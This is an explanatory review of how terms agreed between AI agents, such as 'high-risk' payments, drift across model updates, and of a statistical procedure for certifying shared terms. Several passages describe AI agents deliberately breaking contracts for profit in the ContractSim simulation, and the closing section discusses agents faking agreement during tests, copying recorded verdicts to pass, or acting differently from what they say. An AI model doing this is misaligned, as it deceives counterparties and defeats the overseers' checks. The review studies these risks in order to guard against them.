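On questions of this kind that depended on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of cases from memory, 64% with web search and 81% when it chose from the statute's table of contents as of the date of the case. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 44% with the same table of contents, so a model given the right version of a statute may still apply it incorrectly.

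Prior and colleagues looked for a bias towards recent law by comparing cases from before and after October 2014. With web search, scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other settings, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from the search results, and the researchers call the evidence for a bias in the models themselves mixed. A more direct test would count how many wrong answers followed the current law.

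Agents could use the same remedy for an agreed term by dating each definition and retrieving only the one in force when the case arose. This would guard against retrieving the wrong version, but the updated model would still have to interpret the definition.

### Successive versions on the same cases

Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answers to some kinds of question had changed considerably between March and June of that year. A larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), is more relevant to how an update affects the meaning of an agreed term. Sunkavalli had successive versions of several models grade the same essays under the same instructions. The main set was 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, graded from 0 to 1,000. All but one of the models also graded 1,400 essays in English.

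The table shows the average change in score from one version to the next, as a percentage of the scale. A positive figure means the newer version was more lenient.

| Update | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
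| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −7.1 | −2.0 |

All five changes on the Portuguese essays were larger than chance would explain. An essay that received 650 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would on average receive about 517 from Sonnet 4.6. If the pass mark is 600, the word "pass" would apply to fewer essays after the update, even though the instructions had not changed.

The two versions agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.53. The update had mostly moved the whole scale down. Similarly, two agents could rank payments by risk in nearly the same order and still disagree about where "high-risk" begins.

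Semantic change probably does not explain these shifts. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, but Portuguese speakers surely did not change their idea of a good essay twice so quickly. On the English essays, the second update had the opposite effect. Differences in training are a more likely cause, but Sunkavalli used every model through Amazon's online service and could not separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them. Random variation in the models' answers explains little, because removing it moved average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

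Users cannot always keep the old version. Access to Claude Sonnet 4 ended partway through the study, so it has no scores for English.

An average can also hide changes in individual judgements. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking each question several times to separate lasting changes from random variation. Performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions after a minor update of Llama and on 28% with a new generation of Qwen. Both updates improved some answers and worsened others, and these changes partly cancelled out in the overall gain in accuracy. Asking each question once would have missed 42% of the reliable changes.

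It is hard to predict which judgements an update will spoil. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates of open models, using 3,000 exam questions for each. The newer version's confidence was a fairly good guide to which previously correct answers had become wrong, and most other signals added little. The difference between the two versions' outputs added much more, but almost by definition, since a new answer that differs from a correct old one is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether an update has changed a term's meaning therefore has to run both versions on the same cases.

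### Separating time from other changes

To isolate the effect of time on a term's meaning, researchers could compare models that are identical except for the year of their training text. Each model would classify the same cases, such as 500 descriptions of payments, and researchers would check whether the set labelled "high-risk" changes with the year. Comparing successive commercial versions can't isolate this effect because they differ in many other ways.

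The test would need a control like the shuffled text in the studies of semantic change. Two models trained on the same year's text in different random orders will also disagree on some cases. If they disagree on 45 of the 500, and the models for 2015 and 2025 disagree on 60, most of the disagreement would have arisen even if no time had passed.

A second control would replace "high-risk" with a description, such as "likely to involve fraud". If the judgements change just as much with the description, the models have probably learned something new about payments. If the judgements change only with "high-risk", the more likely cause is a change in how the term is used.

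Several series of models could be used for such a test, but each has a drawback. The single-year models that Thomas and colleagues trained have the cleanest design, but they are small. Kocur describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, each trained from scratch. Nylund and colleagues released more than 500 models for particular periods, but all started from T5 and retain what it had learned from text of other years.

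Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained the largest of these models, with 4 billion parameters, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained it on web text in date order and saved a copy when it reached the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 copy has therefore trained on much more text than the 2017 copy, so a difference between them could come from the amount of training instead of the date. Even after fine-tuning, the models follow instructions poorly, averaging 31% on a standard test, so researchers might do better to compare the probabilities that the models give to "yes" and "no" than to ask for a written judgement.

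In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test resembling the proposed one on eight of these yearly models. They measured how well each model predicted the text of the same 16,239 exam questions and their correct answers. For each item, they divided the standard deviation of the eight results by the average, so a high score means that predictability depended strongly on the year.

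This score doesn't measure whether a word changed its meaning. One high-scoring item stated that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it "impacts the surface of a planet", and neither term is likely to have changed meaning between 2017 and 2024. Su and colleagues were studying how models acquire knowledge, and neither they nor Kelly and colleagues asked the yearly models to apply a term to a fixed set of cases. The models for a first test of this kind already exist, so it would need little more than a list of cases and a few extra training runs for the control.

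## Which terms agreed between AI agents are likely to shift

Two agents agree on a term to the extent that they apply it to the same cases. One way to measure this is the overlap of their extensions:

overlap = (cases to which both agents apply the term) / (cases to which at least one agent applies it)

In the opening example, the policy agent counted 100 of 1,000 payments as high-risk, and the execution agent counted only 20 of those. The overlap between the two high-risk sets is 20/100, or 0.20, although the agents gave the same label to 920 of the 1,000 payments. The share of matching labels is high only because most payments are harmless.

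No published study appears to have followed an agreed term through a series of model updates. Any forecast of which terms will shift is therefore an inference from related research, such as studies of how models follow definitions and carry out contracts.

### Four combinations of fixed and updated models

Suppose on the day of signing, both agents apply "high-risk" to the same 100 payments out of 1,000. Two years later, the bank's staff apply it to those 100 and to another 30 that go to first-time recipients. The table shows how the agents might then label the same 1,000 payments. In this invented example, training on recent text teaches a model the staff's new usage, while a separate update makes the policy agent stricter. Where a cell has two figures, the policy agent's comes first.

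| Models | Payments labelled high-risk | Overlap with each other | Overlap with the meaning at signing | Overlap with the staff's current usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 100 / 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Only the execution agent updated | 100 / 130 | 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| Both updated separately | 70 / 130 | 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 1.00 |
| Both updated on the same text | 130 / 130 | 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

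Two fixed models do not diverge over time in how they use terms if their instructions and documents stay the same, but their usage can diverge from that of the people they work for, as the last column shows.

Fixed models can also disagree more often over time if the cases change. Suppose two agents disagree on 1% of familiar payments and on 20% of payments of a kind that did not exist when they signed their agreement. If the new kind grows to a tenth of all payments, overall disagreement rises from 1% to 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). The increase comes entirely from the new payments, which the agreement did not cover, since neither agent has changed how it labels the old ones.

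When a developer updates only the execution agent, its overlap with the policy agent falls to 0.77 because it has caught up with how the staff use the term. Someone who monitored only the agreement between the two agents would count this improvement as a fault, and would see nothing wrong in the last row, where both agents have abandoned the meaning the term had at signing. A bank that wants its agents to understand its staff would welcome that change, but a supplier that set its price by the old meaning would not.

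Separate updates can add up or cancel out. In the third row, the updates go in opposite directions and the overlap falls to 0.54, though the agents still give 94% of the payments the same label. Nobody can count on updates cancelling out, because a single model can become more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, as Claude Sonnet did when grading essays.

Updating both models on the same text gives the agents the best chance of continuing to agree on what a term means, particularly if they run on copies of the same model. But different models can learn from similar text and still disagree about which cases a term covers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 broad rules adapted from a constitution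 written for Claude. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations did not get a unanimous judgment.

The models disagreed less than this suggests, because a conversation counts even if only one of them dissents. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, half of the conversations would have at least one dissenter. Still, the models often disagreed about rules such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", even though they had probably learned from much of the same web text.

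### What the two laws add

The laws of conformity and innovation describe how far thousands of words shift in meaning, on average, from one decade to the next. An agreement that lasts 11 weeks covers about 2% of a decade, and most words will keep their meanings for that long. The exceptions tend to follow events, which can't be predicted from a word's frequency. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) notes that words can acquire new meanings online within weeks or even days. One of its examples is *twilight*, which gained a new sense around the release of a film with that title.

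*Short-Term Meaning Shift* (2018), which studies changes in an online community over eight years, points out that two people can agree on what a word means during a conversation. Two agents can do the same, and an average over all writers of English is then a poor guide to their term.

Frequently used words can still acquire a special meaning. According to *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (2018), words with a special meaning in programming or football forums were more frequent there than words whose meaning did not vary. The study compares communities rather than periods, so this doesn't contradict the law of conformity. But it is unclear whether the frequency that matters for "high-risk" is its frequency in a bank's messages, where it may be far more common, or in English as a whole.

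Even if the laws hold for short periods, they conflict on the words that agreements often rely on. "Reasonable" and "harmful" are common, so the law of conformity predicts that they will change slowly. They also appear in many contexts, so the law of innovation predicts that they will change quickly. The estimated coefficients vary so much between collections of text that either effect could be larger. For a rare technical term such as "chargeback", the law of conformity predicts fast change and the law of innovation predicts slow change. Measurement noise is also greatest for rare words.

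The laws make the same prediction only for common words with few meanings and rare words with many. If frequency and polysemy scores both follow bell curves, the correlations that Hamilton and colleagues found between them imply that only about 20% to 35% of words are above average on one and below average on the other. Even in the retest that best supports the law of conformity, frequency only weakly predicted which of two words shifted more. The laws are therefore not a useful way to rank agreed terms by their risk of shifting.

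The law of innovation is also a poor guide to whether a term like "reasonable" will shift. It concerns words with several meanings, but the main problem with "reasonable" is that its one relevant meaning has an uncertain boundary. The number of actual cases near that boundary is a better guide, though this too is an inference. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 payments a risk score from 0 to 100, and an update moves its cut-off for "high-risk" by 5 points. About 50 payments change label if the scores are spread evenly, but only four do if four scores lie between the old and new cut-offs.

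By this standard, "harmful" is a riskier term than "payments over $10,000", however often each is used. The parties can estimate the risk before signing by having several models label the same real cases. If the models disagree on many cases, a small change in any one model is likely to change many labels.

### Fixing the model version

The usual remedies protect against different causes of disagreement. The table gives their likely effects.

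| Remedy | After a model update | When people's usage changes | When new kinds of case appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model version | Prevents the update, while the version is available | Keeps the old usage | No help |
| Define the term in the text | Helps if the model follows the definition | Helps unless the definition's own words change | Helps if the definition covers them |
| Attach decided examples | Helps with similar cases | Keeps the old usage | Little help |
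| Date the definition | Little help | Shows which usage applies | No help |
| Name an outside arbiter | Settles disputes that someone notices | Depends on the arbiter | Can decide them |

Fixing the model version is the most direct protection against updates. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) proposes a similar "Choice of Model" clause for contracts between people. The parties name the AI model whose interpretation will carry weight in a dispute, so neither side can pick a favourable model afterwards. The clause should also specify the prompt and the model's tools, since web access can change a model's answer.

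However, their sample clause names a model version "or any successor", and they suggest that a clause without a version number should also include later versions. This is the wrong default for parties who want to preserve one meaning, because a successor may apply the term differently. Those parties would have to name the original version explicitly, and the provider might still withdraw it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. Storing a copy of an open model avoids this problem but gives up later improvements.

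### Definitions and decided examples

A written definition only helps if the model follows it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by moving definitions to different labels. If the label "rally" was given the definition of a march, for example, a model following the definition would label reports of marches "rally". On news reports about protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the moved definitions in 11% of cases and gave the original label in 56%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed them in about a quarter of cases on the same task, but never on a task with 49 labels.

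Fine-tuning two small models on examples with the original labels made them give those labels more often in all six tests, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It made them clearly more likely to follow the changed definitions in only one test. An agent trained heavily on one use of "high-risk" may therefore be harder to redirect with a definition.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) concludes, more favourably, that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, since their performance drops when the definitions are swapped or corrupted. The two results are compatible, because a wrong definition can confuse a model that does not follow it. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, many answers matched neither the moved definition nor the original label.

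Newer models can do much better, as GPT-6-astra did on Wu and Xiao's questions with redefined words. Moving labels also tests a model more harshly than most agreements would, because most would widen or narrow "high-risk" rather than give it another term's meaning. But Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not show whether a model can learn a new boundary, which such an agreement requires.

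The order of the definitions can matter too. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026) reports that clearer definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 score of four open models from 0.457 to 0.633. Yet reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the answers in a sample of 312. Two agents with the same definitions in a different order might therefore disagree.

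A definition may also leave something unspecified. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) found signs that different models fill such gaps differently. Their labels may not reveal the gap, since models can produce plausible labels even for poorly defined categories, as *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out.

Instructions on how to read a rule can reduce this kind of disagreement. For each conversation, He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

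D = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of models that give each answer. With five models, D is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.50 for a vote of four to one and 0.67 for three to two. Average entropy was highest, or nearly so, when the models received no instruction on how to read the rule. An instruction to read it literally, or by its purpose, could bring the answers closer together, though for some rules only a few of the 12 instructions helped. He and colleagues ran this test on the five rules with the most disagreement, which left more room for improvement than usual.

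Every definition also depends on the meaning of its own words. If "high-risk" means "likely to involve fraud or serious loss", the agents can disagree about "likely" and "serious". Defining those words adds more words whose meanings can shift. The parties can stop this by using a measurable criterion, such as "more than $10,000 to an account less than 30 days old". But a fixed threshold is rigid, so criminals can avoid it by sending $9,900.

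Decided examples show which cases a term covers without describing the boundary. In another test by Mishra and colleagues, a program searched a collection of labelled texts for those most similar to each new case and showed them to the model. When the researchers moved every definition to a different label but left the examples' labels unchanged, Mistral-7B's F1 score for the new labels was only about 0.02. When they relabelled the same examples to match the definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the task. Parties who amend a definition should therefore also replace the old examples, or the agents may keep following them.

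Examples help mainly when they resemble the new case. On the two tasks where examples helped most, giving each case the most common label among its nearest examples, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral-7B's improvement. Randomly chosen examples made performance worse. Past payment decisions are therefore likely to help with similar payments but not much with a new kind of fraud.

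### Dates and outside arbiters

Without a date, it is unclear which version of a definition applies. Arbel and Hoffman report that a contract's undated reference to an outside standard normally includes later revisions, but they also cite a drafting manual that states the opposite. Some class-action settlements avoid this problem by naming a particular edition of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.

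Adding a date to a term works well if someone has kept the text it refers to. It is less reliable if the agreement refers only to how people used the term at the time, because no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can interpret "high-risk" as people did in March 2026, for example. A date also doesn't prevent an updated model from interpreting the same definition differently.

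An outside arbiter can give both agents a single answer and decide cases they did not foresee. But someone has to notice a disagreement before the arbiter can settle it. In the opening example, the 80 payments that went through without a flag would never have reached an arbiter.

An AI arbiter is also likely to favour the usual meaning of a term. Arbel and Hoffman removed a term from real contracts and asked AI models, lawyers and members of the public to choose from four options what it had provided. On three contracts, six models averaged 88% correct, lawyers 59% and members of the public 55%. The models scored 87% on 119 more contracts, most of them from 2026.

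Part of this success came from predicting what contracts usually contain. Given only the titles of the three contracts, the models still scored 68%, and one unusual contract accounted for almost all of the drop. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the missing term matched the market or legal default, but only 60% when it did not. For example, one licence let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent, and all six models got that term wrong.

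The models' mistakes also tended to coincide. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, and all six chose the same wrong answer on two of the five contracts that they all got wrong. A panel of AI arbiters could therefore agree on a meaning that the parties had deliberately rejected.

These results are only a rough guide to real disputes. A model sorted the terms into usual and unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that terms which parties wrote down may differ from those they never considered. Still, if two agents adopt an unusual meaning of "high-risk" and leave part of it unwritten, an AI arbiter will probably fill the gap with the common meaning. If the arbiter is later retrained on newer text, the meaning it fills in may also change.

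Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, warns that institutions relying on the same system can all fail in the same way, so widespread use of one arbiter would spread its mistakes. Corbo also notes that the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if dispute-resolution bodies use them to interpret facts or law in cases with legal effects. This legal category is unrelated to suspicious payments, so even the arbiter would need to identify which meaning of "high-risk" a contract used.

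### Broken agreements without changed meanings

An agent can break an agreement it fully understands, so a breach is poor evidence that the meaning of its terms has changed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a supply contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks. In the main version, the customer pays and the caterer delivers meals in alternate weeks. Nobody enforces the contract, and the agents are told to maximise their own gain.

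To study performance separately from negotiation, the researchers gave three models 180 ready-made contracts. The other party was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically because it withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. Difficulty does not explain the breaches, since they remained common even when a party that tried to comply had a 95% chance of success.

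Sajja and Zimmermann used another model to classify the reasons for 375 of these breaches, based on the agents' reasoning and actions. The table shows the averages across the three models.

| Reason for the breach | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, for profit | 93.6% | 55.6% |
| Planning failure, such as too few ingredients | 0% | 35.6% |
| Misreading of the contract | 6.4% | 8.8% |

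The shares are approximate, because the classifying model judged each breach only once and another 72 breaches had no usable reasoning. If those 72 were similar to the rest, misreadings led to a first breach in only about 2% to 3% of games.

Motives mattered more. With the same models and contract terms, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again.

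No update took place during these games, so they show how often agents can break agreements when no meaning has shifted. However, the contracts dealt mostly with prices, quantities and payment dates, which leave little to interpret. An agreement about "high-risk" payments would leave more room for both honest and self-serving misreadings. An agent that earns a fee for every payment it lets through has a reason to read the term narrowly. It would be better evidence of a changed meaning if an agent labelled a case differently than before when it had nothing to gain from either label.

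## Testing whether two agents still apply a term alike

A direct way to test whether two agents apply "high-risk" alike is to show them the same payments and compare their answers. Schoenegger and colleagues turned this into a procedure for certifying terms. A term passes if the agents rarely contradict each other about it. When the agents have to agree on a decision, they use only terms that passed.

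*Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language* addresses a similar question for earlier software agents said to follow a standard language. It gives the language a formal semantics, which makes it possible to check whether they do. English has no such semantics, so Schoenegger and colleagues test behaviour instead.

### Quine's linguist

The test goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the person assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of an expression, for a given speaker at a given time, as everything that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and everything that would prompt dissent. The linguist can only sample these reactions, and accepts "rabbit"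 as a translation if they are close enough to the linguist's own reactions to "Rabbit?".

Quine also pointed out that two people can mean the same thing by a word and still disagree about whether it applies, because they know different facts. A glimpse of a rabbit is usually enough to settle whether "rabbit" applies, but whether someone assents to "bachelor" on seeing a man's face depends on what they know about him. Similarly, two agents might disagree about a payment because only one of them has read a bulletin about a new fraud. The procedure excludes the term whatever the reason for the disagreement, which is the safe choice for a joint decision. But anyone who wants to repair the term needs to know whether the other agent lacks a definition or a piece of news.

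### The procedure

For each term, the procedure has five steps:

1. Both agents judge the same cases. For each one, they answer that the term applies, that it doesn't, or "neutral".
2. A program records every answer in a public ledger that nobody can alter later.
3. The program counts the cases on which both agents gave a definite answer (k) and the contradictions among them (c).
4. It computes an upper bound u on the true contradiction rate.
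5. It certifies the term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and the coverage is high enough. Coverage is k divided by the number of cases on which at least one agent gave a definite answer.

Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation and trace a disputed certificate to particular cases.

The bound is necessary because a small sample can contain few contradictions by luck. Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson bound, where p = c/k is the observed contradiction rate:

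u = [ p + z²/(2k) + z × √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

The constant z depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. If there are no contradictions, p is 0 and the formula shrinks to

u = z² / (k + z²) = 2.706 / (k + 2.706)

With 51 comparisons and no contradictions, u is 5.04%, just above a threshold of 5%. With 52, it is 4.95%, and the term passes. A threshold of 2% would require 133 comparisons. Each contradiction raises the number needed, as the table shows for a threshold of 5%.

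| Contradictions | Comparisons needed, Wilson bound | Comparisons needed, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson method for small samples. The method is approximate, and its real confidence level is sometimes lower than the stated one (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021, *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). It is lower here, because a term with a true contradiction rate just above 5% has a 6.9% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction (0.95^52), when that chance should be at most 5%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method keeps it within 5% but needs six or seven more comparisons.

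Schoenegger and colleagues also overstate what a certificate guarantees. They write that a certified term has a true contradiction rate below the threshold with 95% probability, but the bound only limits the chance that a bad term passes. Suppose agents test 100 terms on 52 cases each, 20 terms never cause a contradiction, and the other 80 have a true rate just above 5%. All 20 good terms pass, and so do about six bad ones, so more than a fifth of the certified terms are bad. This is close to the worst case, since a term with a true rate of 20% would almost never pass.

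### Simulated agents

In the simulations, two agents applied six colour words to 1,000 cases per run, 400 for certification and 600 for checking the result. The threshold was 5%. The researchers turned 5% of the answers into "neutral" and reversed 1% of the rest to imitate the variability of real models.

| Agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Terms certified, average |
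|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The added noise reverses 1% of each agent's answers, so even two identical agents contradict each other about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Under moderate drift, certification therefore removed nearly all the disagreement it could.

The same noise explains why identical agents lost two of their six words on average. A term with 100 comparisons passes only if it has at most one contradiction, and at a true contradiction rate of 2%, the chance of that is only about 40%. With 200 comparisons, the chance of passing is about 63%. Testing on too few cases therefore removes words that the agents do share.

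With random policies, 95 of 100 runs certified no terms. Schoenegger and colleagues rightly count this as a success, because such agents should not rely on a common vocabulary. In those runs the agents had no words left for joint decisions, so the fall from 40.7% to 1.8% doesn't mean that they learned to cooperate. The 1.8% presumably comes from the other five runs.

### Stale certificates

A certificate describes the agents as they were on the day of the test. In a further simulation of 50 rounds, the researchers changed one agent's use of a term in round 10. When the agents kept their old certificates, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

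The average understates the problem. If the agents had four certified terms and three stayed at 2.2%, an average of 4.6% would mean the fourth had reached 11.8%. An operator who watched only the average could conclude that every term was still below the 5% threshold.

Recertification repeats the test on new cases and withdraws any certificate that no longer meets the conditions. In the simulation, this brought disagreement back to about 2% but reduced the certified vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5. In renegotiation, the next step, the agent that has given more definite answers about a term keeps its interpretation, the other agent adopts it, and both take the test again. This raised the certified vocabulary to 4.0 terms.

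Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation a sketch, and it has weaknesses. The number of definite answers is a poor reason to prefer an interpretation, since an agent that never answers "neutral" would usually win, however far it had moved from the meaning at signing. A simulated agent can easily adopt a new interpretation, but a language model may keep its old usage even when it receives a new definition, as the tests with moved definitions showed. Renegotiation can also use many tokens. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026), a study of agent protocols, cites an estimate that agents use thousands of tokens per pair when they negotiate a shared task format in natural language.

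An operator also has to decide when to retest. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever the provider releases a new model version, the agent should be suspended until it passes its checks again. This works only if the operator knows about the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

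A more extreme change, reported in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), is harder to interpret. A score for one model's influence on an adapting agent averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, although the researchers used the same dated version of GPT-4o both times. A fault in the test software could also produce zeros. Regular retesting is still a sensible precaution because it can detect unannounced changes.

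### The test on language models

Schoenegger and colleagues also tried the procedure on two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each version on 150 content-moderation examples, and the mix of labels differed between the two so that they would disagree. The agents then judged 120 cases using six terms, with a threshold of 6%.

"Benign" passed with no contradictions, and "sensitive" passed with a contradiction rate of 2%. On 50 new cases, disagreement was 5.3% across all six terms and 2.6% across the two certified ones, a reduction of 51%.

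These percentages are based on very few contradictions. Two terms and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6% means only one or two contradictions. The 5.3% rate means at most 16 contradictions. Even if the certified terms had a true rate of 5.3%, 77 comparisons would produce two or fewer contradictions about 22% of the time. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on real language models, but it is weak evidence that the procedure reduces their disagreement.

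The four terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate". An operator could not tell a moderation agent limited to "benign" and "sensitive" to escalate harmful posts. This result is useful as a warning, but the operator would still have to repair the four failed terms before the agents could do their job.

### What a low contradiction rate can hide

A term can pass the test even when the agents disagree about most of the cases that matter. In the opening example, the agents contradict each other on 8% of payments, so "high-risk" fails at a threshold of 5%. But suppose risky payments are rarer, and the policy agent counts 30 of 1,000 payments as high-risk, while the execution agent counts only 6 of those 30. The contradiction rate is 2.4% and its upper bound is 3.3%, so the term passes. Yet the execution agent misses 24 of the 30 payments, and the overlap is still 0.20.

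Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found this pattern when six models judged the same chatbot replies. They report raw agreement alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models agreed 90% of the time on whether replies giving advice in areas such as finance were helpful, but alpha was only 0.19. They agreed 92% of the time on whether replies about violence and other overt harms were safe, and alpha was 0.60.

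A low corrected score doesn't prove that judges disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet the corrected score was 0.14. The paper attributes the low score to nearly all the answers being the same. A better test of "high-risk" would include plenty of payments that at least one agent considers high-risk and report both the overlap and the contradiction rate.

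"Neutral" answers can also hide a difference. The simulations required coverage of only 10%. Suppose the policy agent gives a definite answer on 520 payments, and the execution agent agrees on 52 of them and answers "neutral" on the other 468. The term passes because there are no contradictions and coverage is exactly 10%, even though the execution agent gave no definite answer on 90% of the payments.

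### Noise, and which agent moved

Two copies of the same model can also give conflicting answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often a model version's answers conflicted with its earlier ones when researchers repeated the questions. At 7%, a term could not reliably pass a test that allows at most 5% disagreement, even if both agents ran on that version.

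Noise can be much greater when the judgement is difficult. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), six models applied written principles to pairs of chatbot replies. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured in 72% of cases, while a single model agreed with itself in 80.5%. Noise could therefore account for about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models. Rewriting the principles to make them less ambiguous raised agreement between models only to 73%. A program had generated these principles, so terms that people choose with care might be applied more consistently.

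Noise harms a joint decision as much as a real difference in meaning does, so the procedure is right to count it. But testing whether an update changed a term's meaning requires separating the two. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes counting a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same set-up.

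Recertification has another gap. It shows that two agents have moved apart but not which of them moved. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, instead compares a system with its own previous version:

D = share of cases that the two versions decide differently

It estimates D on a fixed set of cases and recommends testing each update on fresh cases too. The ledger already contains the data needed for the fixed set. If the policy agent repeats all its old verdicts on 1,000 payments and the execution agent changes 30, the execution agent's use of the term has changed. Fresh cases are still necessary because the fixed set can't include kinds of payment that appeared later.

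### Cases outside the sample

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. If a new kind of payment makes up 2% of the total, a random sample of 52 has a 35% chance of containing none (0.98^52). The agents could then receive a certificate for "high-risk" and still contradict each other on every payment of that kind. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) makes the more general point that a certificate based on past cases can't guarantee anything about later ones unless we assume conditions stay stable.

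The wording of a case can also change an agent's answer. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested ten language models on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms led to inconsistent answers about 20 percentage points more often than changes such as reformatting or reordering. Agents might therefore agree on neatly written test cases but disagree when customers describe the same payments in their own words. Testers can present each case in several wordings, but 13 payments in four wordings each are not 52 independent comparisons.

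Certifying single words creates a similar problem. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents could pass separate tests on "high" and "risk" but differ on "high-risk". Testing the whole phrase as one term solves this but requires more tests. Disagreement is also more likely when a decision combines terms. If a decision depends on three terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, the agents could differ in up to 15% of cases.

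The procedure also compares only two agents at a time. If agents A and B contradict each other in 5% of cases, and so do B and C, then A and C could contradict each other in up to 10%. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but checking every pair takes little extra work if all ten judge the same cases, because the ledger then contains the verdicts for every pair.

### Dishonest answers and shared mistakes

An agent could pretend to agree during the test and apply the term differently afterwards. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought this was probably beyond current models. That assumption is no longer safe, and agents in the ContractSim simulation already broke agreements deliberately when they benefited from doing so. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and keeping some cases hidden. A public ledger makes hidden cases more important, since an agent could look up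 the other agent's recorded verdicts and copy them.

An honest agent may also say one thing about a payment when asked and treat the payment differently in its work. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* warns that testing what an agent says can miss a change in what it does. Operators could reduce this risk by mixing test payments into the normal workload.

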